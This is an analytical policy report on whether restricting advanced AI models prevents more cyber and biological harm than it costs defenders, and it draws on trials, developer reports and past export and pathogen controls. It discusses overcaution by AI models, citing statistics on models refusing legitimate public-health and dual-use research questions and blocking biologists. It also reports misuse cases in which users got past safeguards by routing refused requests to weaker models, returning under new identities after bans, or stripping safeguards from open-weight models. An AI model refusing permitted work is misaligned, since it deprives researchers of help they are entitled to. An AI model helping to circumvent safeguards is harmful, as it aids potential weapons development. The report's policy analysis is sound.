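Saxe wants developers to make the strongest closed models widely available, with monitoring to catch abuse. He argues that defenders greatly outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before they release it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so AI adds less to what they can do. They also avoid closed models, where the developer can watch and block them, and use open ones instead.

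Some of these arguments are stronger than others. Developers can scan new code before anyone attacks it, but this does little to protect a hospital running ten-year-old equipment. The point about skilled attackers does not cover unskilled ones, who stand to gain the most from a model that does the difficult work for them. They could also download an open-weight model, but running a large one and retraining it for attacks takes money and expertise. The spying campaign that Anthropic reported shows that monitoring does not keep every attacker away from closed models.

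CEPA reaches a similar conclusion to Saxe's. It argues that restrictions will at best delay determined hackers and at worst leave defenders behind them, and cites Hugging Face's experience as evidence that safeguards weaken defence. That case is a strong argument for giving a company under attack a model that refuses less, but not for giving everyone the same model. A developer could have vetted a known organisation like Hugging Face in advance.

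Ee and Kraprayoon would temporarily limit access to the strongest models so that selected defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers have similar tools. They admit that this delays useful products, makes developers' claims harder to check and divides organisations into those with access and those without. They also think a head start is useless unless governments help the weaker defenders, for example by paying for industry-specific tools and sending engineers to install them.

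Both policies work better with fast patching, but wide access depends on it more. For example, a serious flaw might take nine months to repair, and attackers might need six months to find a substitute for a restricted model. If the developer releases the model to everyone, attackers can look for the flaw at once, and the system is exposed for up to nine months. If a selected defender starts work six months before attackers can, the exposure falls to three months. A defender who is not selected and starts only when attackers do still faces up to nine months of exposure, beginning six months later.

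If the repair takes eight days instead, wide release exposes the system for about a week, and many more defenders can use the model from the start. A strict limit would then prevent very little harm, and could easily do more harm than it prevented. A well-run company that owns its code and can update it centrally is roughly in this position. Open-source volunteers, hospitals and water companies are much closer to the nine-month case.

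Saxe and CEPA would therefore be right if most organisations repaired software quickly. In late 2026 many could not, and giving more people a tool for finding flaws would have added to a backlog that maintainers were already failing to clear. This favours a limit of a few months on the ability to run whole attacks, while leaving scanning and patch-writing open to everyone. Once attackers have an equivalent open-weight model, the limit only hinders defenders.

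Defenders can also depend less on patching by putting unneeded code out of attackers' reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic used Claude to look for such code in 25 open-source projects. In OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, strangers could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code for a feature that was off by default. The maintainers changed the next version so that people who have not logged in can no longer reach about 20% of the code. Any flaws in that code, including undiscovered ones, are now much harder to exploit from outside, but only on machines running the new version.

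## Biology: attacks prevented and defences lost

A hacker can turn a suspected flaw into a working exploit entirely on a computer. Someone planning a biological attack also has to obtain materials, handle them in a laboratory, produce enough of the agent and release it, so a rule on AI models affects only part of the attack. Defenders face a similar limit, because a vaccine designed on a computer still has to go through trials and be manufactured. The attacks prevented and the defences lost are therefore both harder to estimate than in cyber security. Nobody can count averted outbreaks as Anthropic counts patches, and no publicly documented biological attack appears to have depended on a model's help.

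### What remains hard when information is free

Steph Guerra says in an interview with RAND that getting information from a model is "one small step" towards an attack. An attacker also needs laboratory skill, and written instructions leave out much of what biologists know from practice, such as how healthy cells look under a microscope. The attacker must also obtain materials, but companies that make synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders, and US rules limit who may hold dangerous pathogens. Someone with both the skill and the materials still has to produce and release the agent.

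General models help people who lack knowledge by explaining, planning and suggesting what went wrong. Biological design tools are more useful to people with enough training to judge and test the results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that then worked in a laboratory. A dangerous pathogen needs several properties at once, so designing a weapon is much harder than designing one working protein.

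General models and biological design tools are starting to merge, because the models can now operate the tools and write instructions for laboratory robots. Chan and colleagues describe a robotic system that grew cells about as well as people do. If such equipment becomes common, attackers' lack of manual skill will protect the public less than it does now.

How much a restriction prevents also depends on the attacker. The table draws on Chan and colleagues and on Guerra, but its last column is partly a judgement.

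| Attacker | What models may add | What still stands in the way | Likely effect of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Explanations, plans, help with mistakes | Skill, materials, production | Largest, if no other model serves as well |
| Trained person or small group | Knowledge from neighbouring fields, faster troubleshooting | Materials, production | Moderate |
| Insider at a laboratory | Advice outside their own specialty | Supervision and security at work | Small, because an insider can pass identity checks |
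| State programme | Speed, more designs to test | Fear of discovery and retaliation | Small |

A state programme gains less from a model in relative terms because it already has experts and equipment. Chan and colleagues point out that even a modest gain could matter more in a state programme, which can act on it.

### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on laboratory skill comes from the Active Site trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76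 had only the internet.

Participants were not taught how to do the tasks, so they had to work out a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether they grew cells, assembled DNA and produced a virus. Four people with models (5.2% of their group) and five without (6.6%) completed all three tasks, so the trial found no significant uplift.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

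Other results suggest the models helped a little. In growing cells, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, and the first group finished about six days earlier. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis combining all the tasks, the estimated improvement was about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This range is compatible with no benefit or a doubling, but it makes a tenfold improvement very unlikely for these people and models.

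The participants' experience helps explain the small effect. Models often gave them wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices would have struggled to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because videos show how to do the manual work.

The trial made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. It supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and could now use much better models. The trial is therefore good evidence that models did not turn novices into competent virologists in mid-2025, but weaker evidence about what models could do for novices at the end of 2026.

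### Novices and experts at a computer

Models help far more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and programming tasks from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, making it about three and a half times as high. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

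This study included the virology test mentioned earlier, on which novices with models scored 28% and experts 22%. Novices with only the internet scored 5%, so the uplift on that test was large. The comparison with experts is less impressive, though, because they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. On many of the tests, the models also did better alone than with a novice's help.

Models gave no advantage on one long virology task, for which both groups received the most relevant scientific paper. People with models scored 53% and those without 58%. This may mean that models mainly help novices find the right information, though an omission in the instructions and some refusals make the result less reliable.

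Nearly 90% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. This suggests that the safeguards of 2025 often let through dual-use questions, which serve both harmful and legitimate purposes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards barely reduce misuse, but the result doesn't support a claim that strong, because the participants were answering test questions and the researchers inferred the absence of difficulty from what participants wrote.

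People with some training may gain more from models than novices do because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on planning tasks with models and 0.37 with only the internet, although even the best plans were not fully workable. No laboratory trial appears to have tested trained biologists, who are most likely to turn better advice into results.

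### What developers found in 2026

Developers set their own thresholds for dangerous biological abilities and add safeguards when a model reaches one. In *BioTIER*, a study of how models handle biological questions, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) summarise several of these findings:

- Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known biological weapons. It found that the model did not reach its next threshold, which concerns help for experts and new kinds of weapon.
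- OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 at its "High" level for biology and chemistry.
- Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level but added precautionary safeguards.

Anthropic made a stronger claim about its next generation of models in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which says that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, including capabilities available nowhere else. If that is right, restricting Fable 5 prevents more harm than the 2025 trial suggests. But developers choose these thresholds, run the tests and interpret the results. They have commercial reasons to make a model sound both powerful and safe, so it is hard to tell whether any bias overstates or understates the risk.

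Anthropic's evidence of actual misuse is more ambiguous. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of biological research that might support weapons. All five involved models weaker than Fable and Mythos. Three concerned viruses and two toxins, according to Tom's Hardware (*Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors*).

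In one case, a classifier blocked a user's request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus spread more easily. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. The user had reached Claude through an intermediary platform that automatically sent refused requests to models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator later returned under new identities.

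In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning animal experiments on a dangerous virus. Safeguards kept the researcher from using Anthropic's stronger models, and the weaker ones helped mainly with data analysis and study design. Anthropic estimated that these weaker models gave only limited uplift.

These people differ from the novices in the laboratory trial, since at least two of the five projects had links to state or military institutions, which would already have had trained staff. The research might also have been legitimate, because scientists study how viruses become more dangerous to recognise a natural threat early. Anthropic could not establish harmful intent in every case, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Anthropic cảnh báo nguy cơ AI bị lợi dụng phát triển*, a Vietnamese account of the report. An analyst could therefore count the same blocked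 request as an attack prevented or as defensive research lost.

The five cases are also a selection. Báo Gia Lai reports that a 30-day review found about 35 separate cases of worrying research. It also reports that Anthropic still rates the risk of its models contributing to biological or chemical weapons as low but not zero.

### Estimates of the risk

Estimates of L depend on expert opinion because there are no attacks to count. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong records in 2025 on the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by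 April 2025.

The survey also asked about a scenario in which AI enables half of non-experts to make a living virus. The median expert put the yearly risk in that scenario at 1.25%, or 0.4% if developers had to keep model weights private and protect their models against bypasses, and DNA companies had to screen customers and orders.

Those measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. They would save an expected 850 lives a year if the epidemic killed 100,000 people, and 85,000 a year if it killed ten million. The size of the epidemic can therefore change L a hundredfold, even with the probabilities fixed.

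The estimate combines safeguards on models with compulsory DNA screening, so it does not show that the safeguards would achieve this by themselves. It also assumes that frontier models have closed weights, although capable open-weight models already exist. The scenario is far from the results of the laboratory trial, in which only about one in twenty participants with models completed the core tasks.

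A later survey suggests that the 1.5% figure was too high. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people about the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028. The participants' median estimate was again 0.3%, even though o3 had already passed the test that experts in the first survey had linked to a 1.5% risk. The second survey had different participants and a slightly wider definition of an outbreak, but these differences are unlikely to explain a fivefold gap. People may give a test result more weight when it is hypothetical than after a model has achieved it.

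These participants also expected 27% of novices with models to complete the trial's core tasks, but 5.2% did. After hearing the result, they lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates varied widely, with the middle half of first-round answers ranging from 0.005% to 1%.

For a policymaker, this disagreement matters more than the exact median. A restriction that is clearly worthwhile at a yearly risk of 1% may do more harm than good at 0.005%. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would help. The participants said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with only 5% of those without.

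### How easily attackers can switch

A user who meets a refusal can try another model. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models with 398 questions that they thought models should refuse to answer for the general public. The strictest model refused 96.4% of them and the most permissive only 5.6%. For 379 of the questions, the most permissive model usually gave an answer, and adding the other 51 models raised the total only to 388, so someone who just wants an answer rarely needs to look beyond that model.

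The researchers recorded whether each reply contained the requested information, but did not check whether that information was accurate or would work in a laboratory. Many of the permissive models were older or smaller, and open-weight models still trail the best closed ones in ability. That gap in ability is less reassuring given RAND's finding that people can cheaply remove the safeguards from capable open-weight models.

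The substitution share u is thus probably high for textbook knowledge and routine planning. It may be low for the most advanced help, if Anthropic is right about Fable 5, but it will rise as other models improve. Restricting help with the hardest tasks prevents more harm and blocks fewer people than restricting help with ordinary biology.

Voluntary safeguards can also change quickly. Between May and July 2026, the share of risky questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from about 67% to 52%. Gemini's improvement barely affected its answers to harmless questions. A legal requirement for safeguards could prevent sudden drops in refusals, and it would have little effect on defenders if other developers could match Gemini's result.

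Such a requirement would do less about biological design tools. An analysis cited by Chan and colleagues counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Researchers examined 57 of the most advanced, and 61.5% of those they considered potentially dangerous were fully open source. Developers can leave dangerous data out of a tool's training. Evo 2's developers excluded data on viruses known to infect humans from the genetic model's training, but other researchers later gave it a modest ability in that area by training it further.

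### Defence in layers

RAND's strategy against a pandemic-scale attack does not rely on models alone. Its four layers are:

- managing access to dangerous information, including through stronger safeguards on models;
- keeping attackers from getting materials, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA;
- detecting misuse early through monitoring;
- responding quickly to an attack and identifying who carried it out, which may deter others.

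Guerra thinks that safeguards might stop a lone attacker but would not by themselves slow a sophisticated state programme, though early detection and the threat of being identified might. Her argument supports modest restrictions on models, because the other layers of defence can stop some attackers who get past the restrictions.

Unlike restrictions on models, DNA screening works whichever model an attacker used. It also hinders defenders little, because most have a recognised employer and can explain an order. Its main weakness is incomplete coverage, since an attacker can look for a company that does not screen, and benchtop machines increasingly let laboratories make DNA themselves.

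### A patch for DNA screening

Screening software usually compares an order with known dangerous sequences. Design tools threaten this method because people can use them to change much of a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its function. A team led by Microsoft researchers tested this problem in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025. The team used openly available tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern into more than 70,000 variants, then ran the variants through four screening programs. The team did this entirely on computers, without making any of the proteins.

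The programs did not reliably recognise the redesigned versions. Before publishing, the team warned the US government and the software makers, who improved their programs. The updated programs caught about 97% of the variants most likely to keep their original function.

This resembles a software patch more closely than almost anything else in biodefence does. Defenders used an attacker's method to find a weakness, kept the details private while companies repaired it, and then published their findings. The repair required only an update at each company that screens, not a clinical trial or a factory. It does not protect against suppliers that fail to install the update or do not screen at all.

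To find the weakness, the team had to be able to redesign dangerous proteins, as an attacker would. Safeguards on general models might well block that work. They would not have hindered the team in 2025, because it used specialised tools that were already public, but they may hinder the next round. Chan and colleagues report that general models equipped with suitable tools now beat the median expert on computer tests of evading DNA screening, so screening companies will want to test their software against those models before attackers do.

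### Vaccines, treatments and outbreak detection

AI design tools have produced measurable results in drug and vaccine research. According to Chan and colleagues, Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo designed proteins that bound to seven targets between 3 and 300 times more strongly than those from earlier methods. Strong binding makes an antibody useful, but a drug must also be safe and survive in the body. In another project, 97% of a set of AI-designed antimicrobial molecules showed activity in experiments. A third project used AI to stabilise a viral surface protein, a common step in making a vaccine.

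Most of these results came from specialised tools, so losing access to a general model would not have prevented them. But general models are catching up. Claude has independently designed binding proteins that worked in laboratory tests. A biologist could also use a general model to choose tools, run them and interpret the results, which might save weeks of work. Safeguards could hinder defenders most in this kind of work, because Anthropic treats virology, toxicology and molecular design as dual-use and blocks them in Fable 5.

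Faster design does not get a vaccine to patients much sooner when design is already quick. Moderna settled on the design of its covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists shared the virus's genome. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. An AI model that designed it instantly would have saved two days out of more than eleven months, most of which went on trials, manufacture and review.

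The design was quick because scientists had spent years studying related viruses. AI could help more with a poorly understood virus, or by preparing vaccine designs before an outbreak. It might also shorten trials and manufacturing by helping with paperwork or production faults, and safeguards have little reason to block that help. There are few public measurements of how much time any of this saves.

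A few weeks without a model would usually have little effect on public health that year, so V, the yearly value of access, looks small. But most vaccines take far longer to develop than the covid-19 vaccines did, and a formula covering one year gives almost no weight to a treatment that will reach patients in ten years. A policymaker who counted only this year's benefits would therefore underestimate the harm done by a long-lasting restriction.

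Outbreak detection can bring benefits within days and rarely needs anything that safeguards block. Software scans news, hospital records or sewage data for unusual patterns, and people investigate what it finds. On 30 December 2019 HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, sent an alert about the outbreak in Wuhan, but rated the danger only three out of five. The Associated Press later reported that ProMED, a mailing list run by human experts, published a more detailed warning about half an hour after the alert. Better models might judge the danger more accurately, and a version with the usual safeguards should be able to read news reports and compare case numbers. Studying what makes a newly found virus dangerous is more likely to require reduced safeguards.

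### Legitimate research that safeguards block

A cautious developer may block almost all biology questions, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. When it released the model in June 2026, it passed these questions to a less capable one. In August it introduced a more precise classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. Patients, students and doctors with everyday questions gained most. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

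Anthropic defends the original restriction on the grounds that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. This argument is reasonable for programmers, who got Fable sooner. Biologists got little from the early release, but they still had some help, because by August the blocked questions went to Opus 5, another capable model. The loss to defenders is the difference in how well the two models help with their work, which nobody appears to have measured.

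Other models block less. Marshall and colleagues also asked 144 harmless questions, many of them close to dangerous subjects, and most models answered more than 98% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was best at refusing risky questions, answered only 76.3%, and most of its mistaken refusals were on questions close to dangerous subjects. Public health staff often work close to those subjects, so they probably meet more refusals than an ordinary biology student does.

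The effect on dual-use research is much larger. Of the 398 risky questions, 149 concerned research that Marshall and colleagues thought verified scientists should be able to ask about. Sonnet 4.6 answered only about 14 of the 398, so even if all 14 were among the 149, it refused at least nine in ten of the questions a legitimate specialist might need to ask. For such work, k is close to one under the strictest safeguards unless the developer offers vetted access for biologists.

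These figures come from test questions, and a real research team may ask a different mix of questions. Claude's refusals at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention show that the problem occurs in practice, but a useful estimate of k would require a log of blocked requests and the time lost to each.

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab could provide such a log, since some of its projects should run well on ordinary models while others will need models with reduced safeguards. The trusted access that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised would help with the latter. But the companies' computing and model credits cannot pay for clinical trials or vaccine factories, so the lab may produce promising designs faster than Britain can test and manufacture them.

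## What two earlier controls cost defenders

Governments regulated hacking tools and dangerous pathogens long before AI models could help with either, and in both fields the rules also applied to people who do defensive work. In December 2013, a group of countries agreed to control exports connected with "intrusion software", the kind of program that spies and criminals use to get into other people's devices. The US Congress had tightened controls in 2001 and 2002 on laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, which the rules call select agents.

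### How a rule against spyware caught security research

The countries belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods whose export they will control. It had 41 members in 2015, and each had to put the lists into its own law. According to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), the 2013 additions to the lists covered internet monitoring centres and the spyware that governments plant on people's devices.

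The arrangement defined intrusion software, roughly, as software designed to evade a device's monitoring or defeat its protection, and then to take data from the device or make it run instructions from outside. Exporters needed a licence for products specially designed to generate, deliver or operate intrusion software, and for the technical know-how ("technology" in export law) required to develop it. They did not need one for the intrusion software itself.

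An exploit can fit this definition whether a spyware company or a security researcher wrote it. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's software. To prove the flaw is real, she sends the company an exploit and explains how it works. Her explanation is also know-how for developing intrusion software. Responding to a live attack raises the same problem, because the victim may need to send notes on the attackers' methods to analysts in several countries within hours.

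The US published its draft rule in May 2015, seven months after the EU adopted the same controls (Export Law Blog, 2015). The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) that the controls would cover proprietary research on vulnerabilities and penetration-testing products, which companies use to find holes in their own defences. Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada. Officials would look favourably on some applications, such as those for government users in Britain and Australia, but would normally refuse those for anything that had or supported zero-day exploits. They could also demand to see source code.

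Exports to the US government or on its behalf were exempt from the start. Private defenders had no such exemption. The bureau admitted that it did not know how the rule would affect businesses, and asked them whether it would harm their research or their ability to protect their networks.

The draft received almost 300 comments. *Information Security Controls* (2021), published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, summarises the main objections, which were that the wording was too broad, licences would burden legitimate work, and the control on know-how could cripple research. Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance, also thought the draft lacked clear protection for researchers. Because export rules do not apply to published information, a researcher under the draft could have posted an exploit online for everyone, including criminals, without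 a licence, but might have needed one to warn the software's maker in private.

The United States dropped the draft and renegotiated the text with the other members in 2016 and 2017. In December 2017 the arrangement published three main changes. It limited the control on tools to those for "command and control" of intrusion software, exempted know-how exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident, and exempted products that only provide basic software updates.

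The US rule followed in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original agreement. It included a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets exporters send controlled items to most countries without a licence. The exception does not apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the item on a system without the system owner's permission. The rule also restricts the exception's use for sales to governments in countries that raise security or arms-control concerns, and to many private buyers in a smaller group of countries that includes China and Russia.

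Even in that smaller group, private defenders can receive controlled items for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents, but the rules are stricter for government defenders. A researcher can explain a flaw to a government response team in any of the restricted countries, but may need a licence to send the team a controlled tool, unless the team belongs to Cyprus, Israel or Taiwan.

The bureau expected the rule to have little impact. The law firm DLA Piper was less optimistic in its analysis, *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), which called the exception "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow subset of exports. A large security company can pay lawyers to work out whether the exception applies, but a volunteer who has found one flaw may just not send the tool.

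### Whether the control stopped harmful sales

The control gave governments some power over spyware companies. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of the spyware maker Hacking Team, which then needed permission for each sale outside the EU. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher, a Munich company, with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence.

Neither case shows how many sales the control prevented. Hacking Team could still apply for individual licences, and the Turkish sale had already gone through. Counting prevented sales would require knowing which applications governments refused and roughly how many of the refused customers bought from a supplier elsewhere. But both companies sold finished spyware, so exempting vulnerability research in 2017 probably removed little of whatever protection the control provided.

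The harm to defenders is also hard to measure. The US draft never took effect, so the objections to it were predictions. The clearest documented loss was in Japan, which had adopted the 2013 text. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from running a hacking contest in Tokyo, citing the difficulty of getting export licences in time. Researchers at such contests demonstrate flaws in phones and other products so that the makers can fix them.

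### The select agent rules

*Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018) traces the American pathogen rules to Larry Wayne Harris, a member of a white supremacist group who illegally obtained plague bacteria from a US culture collection. A 1996 law led to rules on transfers between laboratories. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress extended the rules to cover possessing and using pathogens. It also barred access by "restricted persons", including people with criminal records and nonresident foreigners from designated countries, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*.

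Laboratories that work with these agents have three main kinds of duty:

- **Registration.** A laboratory must register with the federal programme before it possesses, uses or transfers a listed agent.
- **Background checks.** The FBI searches electronic records on everyone who will have access. An approval lasted five years at first and has lasted three since 2012.
- **Inventories and security.** A laboratory must write a security plan, audit its stocks, control who enters, and report suspicious activity and missing material, as Boston University explains to its researchers.

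In 2012 the government added stricter rules for the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1. Laboratories holding them must have a third physical barrier and an intrusion alarm, and must continually assess their staff. These changes followed the FBI's conclusion that Bruce Ivins, who had worked for 30 years at an army research institute, had sent the anthrax letters. Ivins died before any trial. If the FBI was right, a criminal records check would probably not have stopped him, which is why the new rules place more emphasis on monitoring behaviour.

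Nobody can say with confidence how many attacks the rules have prevented. Theft from laboratories is rare, and a trained microbiologist can isolate some of the listed agents from nature.

### Papers per million dollars

The effect on research is easier to study. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, counted papers on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus, before and after the laws. They tracked how many researchers wrote them, how many authors joined or left, and which institutions worked together. They compared these with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent. They also divided the number of papers by the research funding awarded.

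The field grew after 2002. It produced more papers, attracted more new authors and involved more organisations. However, each dollar bought much less.

| Papers per $1 million of funding | Before 2002 | After 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 |

Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, gave Grant the anthrax figures reported in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. The Ebola figures are in Graber's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, which adds that the ratio for the comparison organism, *Klebsiella*, did not change. Authors also left select agent research at a higher rate than before, but the rate did not rise in *Klebsiella* research.

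Casman told Grant that the laws had inhibited collaboration with foreign scientists, but the published results are more mixed. American and foreign authors wrote more Ebola papers together after 2002. They wrote fewer together only in anthrax research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria, which is odd because the rules regulate possession.

The scientists Casman interviewed blamed paperwork for much of the lost efficiency. They had to record exact volumes even when they moved samples between containers in the same laboratory, and some said their work took twice as long. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the army's infectious disease institute, told Grant that it took her about a month to get clearance to enter a top-security laboratory in 1998. By 2010, new staff needed six to nine months before they could start training in a lower-security one. She had also spent nine months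 trying to get a sample of a virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan.

### Why the study cannot isolate the rules

Funding for this research rose sharply at the same time as the rules came in. The biodefence budget of the main civilian funder, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, rose from $200 million in 2001 to an average of $1.6 billion a year from 2004. An increase that large can lower the number of papers per dollar even without new rules, because new teams take years to publish and some of the money pays for work that yields few papers, such as preparing a vaccine for manufacture. If two thirds of the later anthrax money had gone to work that produced no papers, and the rest had been as productive as before, the ratio would have fallen from 17 to below six.

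The comparison with *Klebsiella* can rule out a general change in scientific publishing, but it cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the boom in biodefence funding, because *Klebsiella* researchers did not get that money. Comparing research on regulated anthrax strains with research on exempt ones would be more informative, because both could draw on the new funding, provided one could separate their grants.

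Some of the burden also came from rules that went beyond federal law. Hensley said that the army imposed such rules, and *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* confirms that several agencies had stricter programmes of their own. The two- to fivefold rise in cost is therefore good evidence that select agent research became less efficient, but weaker evidence of how much the 2001 and 2002 laws contributed.

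The number can still help with the trade-off between prevention and defence. With a fixed budget, doubling the cost of research has the same effect as blocking half of it (k = 0.5 in the earlier formula), and a fivefold rise has the same effect as blocking 80% (k = 0.8). The effect of the rules alone was probably smaller, because the boom explains some of the rise. American research output did not fall, because funding grew even faster than costs. If anthrax research had shared equally in an eightfold increase in funding, it would have produced about 40% more papers than before, even at three per million dollars. A government that restricts AI models without giving its defenders more money cannot expect the same result.

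### Laboratories that gave up

National totals can hide large losses at particular laboratories. Berger and colleagues interviewed researchers, companies and public health staff about the rules, and found that many institutions had stopped working with select agents and that security costs were a major reason. Some let their registration lapse after the government finalised the rules in 2005, and others left after the 2012 changes.

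Public health and veterinary laboratories, which may be the first to see an unusual disease in a town or a herd, had particular trouble. Many of their buildings are old, their budgets are tight, and their staff test for many diseases in shared, open rooms. A university could put its Tier 1 work in one locked room and vet only the few people who used it, but a veterinary laboratory might have to vet nearly everyone, which could cost more than $2,000 a person for Tier 1 agents.

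Drug companies fared better. Small and medium-sized firms usually pay contract laboratories to do their select agent studies, which include the cost of security in their fees. The government funds most of this work, so it ends up paying for the security its rules require, and the same biodefence budget buys less research.

Berger and colleagues interviewed a limited number of people and could not say how common each problem was. But the interviews help explain how paperwork and delays could cause the loss of efficiency that Dias and colleagues measured. An institution that pays for guards out of a research budget has less left for experiments, and a two-year grant is hard to complete if a new scientist waits months for clearance.

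### The two controls compared

| | Intrusion software | Select agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who bore the cost | Private researchers and security firms | Laboratories, and the government through higher contract prices |
| Effect on defence | Some cross-border work stopped; no overall measure | Research grew but cost more; some laboratories left |
| Time to correction | Four years to the amended text, nearly eight to the US rule | No general relaxation by 2017; later revisions added duties |
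| Exemptions | US government at the start, private researchers after protest | Diagnosis and emergencies at the start, but not most research |

The 2002 pathogen law made better allowance for defenders than the 2013 software control did. It exempted laboratories that identify a select agent in a patient's sample, as long as they report the agent and promptly hand it over or destroy it. It also allowed temporary exemptions in a public health emergency. But scientists who needed a live pathogen to develop a vaccine generally had to register like everyone else. Using an exemption also takes work, since staff have to document it, as Berger and colleagues point out.

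Cyber defenders got a better correction than biologists because they could object before the American rule took effect, while biologists were already working under their rules when they complained. In 2009, seven years after the main law, the National Academies' *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* recommended a permanent advisory committee that would include working researchers. The 2012 revision concentrated the strictest duties on the most dangerous agents, but it gave laboratories holding those agents more work.

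Public consultation therefore seems worth the delay when a rule affects many kinds of defender, because officials cannot foresee every use. Defenders had no chance to comment on the June 2026 export order covering Anthropic's models.

### Differences from a hosted AI model

The June order was about cyber skills, but it also took Fable 5 away from biologists. Neither earlier control covered a product that both hackers and biologists use, so the badly drafted 2015 rule on exploits could not have taken equipment from a vaccine laboratory.

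A mistaken rule on a hosted model is easier to correct than the wording of a 41-country agreement, but it can affect every user on the same day, as the June order did. A team that loses a hosted model may also have to stop work until it finds another, whereas a laboratory that fell behind with its paperwork still had its freezers and trained staff.

The costs would also fall on different people. Laboratories pay for their own locks and background checks, while the developer of a hosted model can do most of the vetting and spread the expense across its customers. A restriction could therefore cost a small hospital or a county health department less than the select agent rules cost public laboratories. But if vetting a small customer costs the developer more than the customer pays, the developer has a reason not to offer that customer the model.

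## Whether regulation can go further in biology than in cyber

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, an essay by a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, recommends keeping advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default. Saxe wants nearly the opposite for hacking, with the strongest models widely available and monitored. Both could be right if regulation should go further in biology than in cyber security.

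The argument for regulating AI more strictly in biology than in cyber has five premises: the worst harm is greater in biology, defenders there take longer to turn a model's help into protection, fewer organisations need an exemption from the restrictions, attackers have poorer substitutes for a restricted model, and an attack requires physical materials that governments can control.

### The size of the worst case

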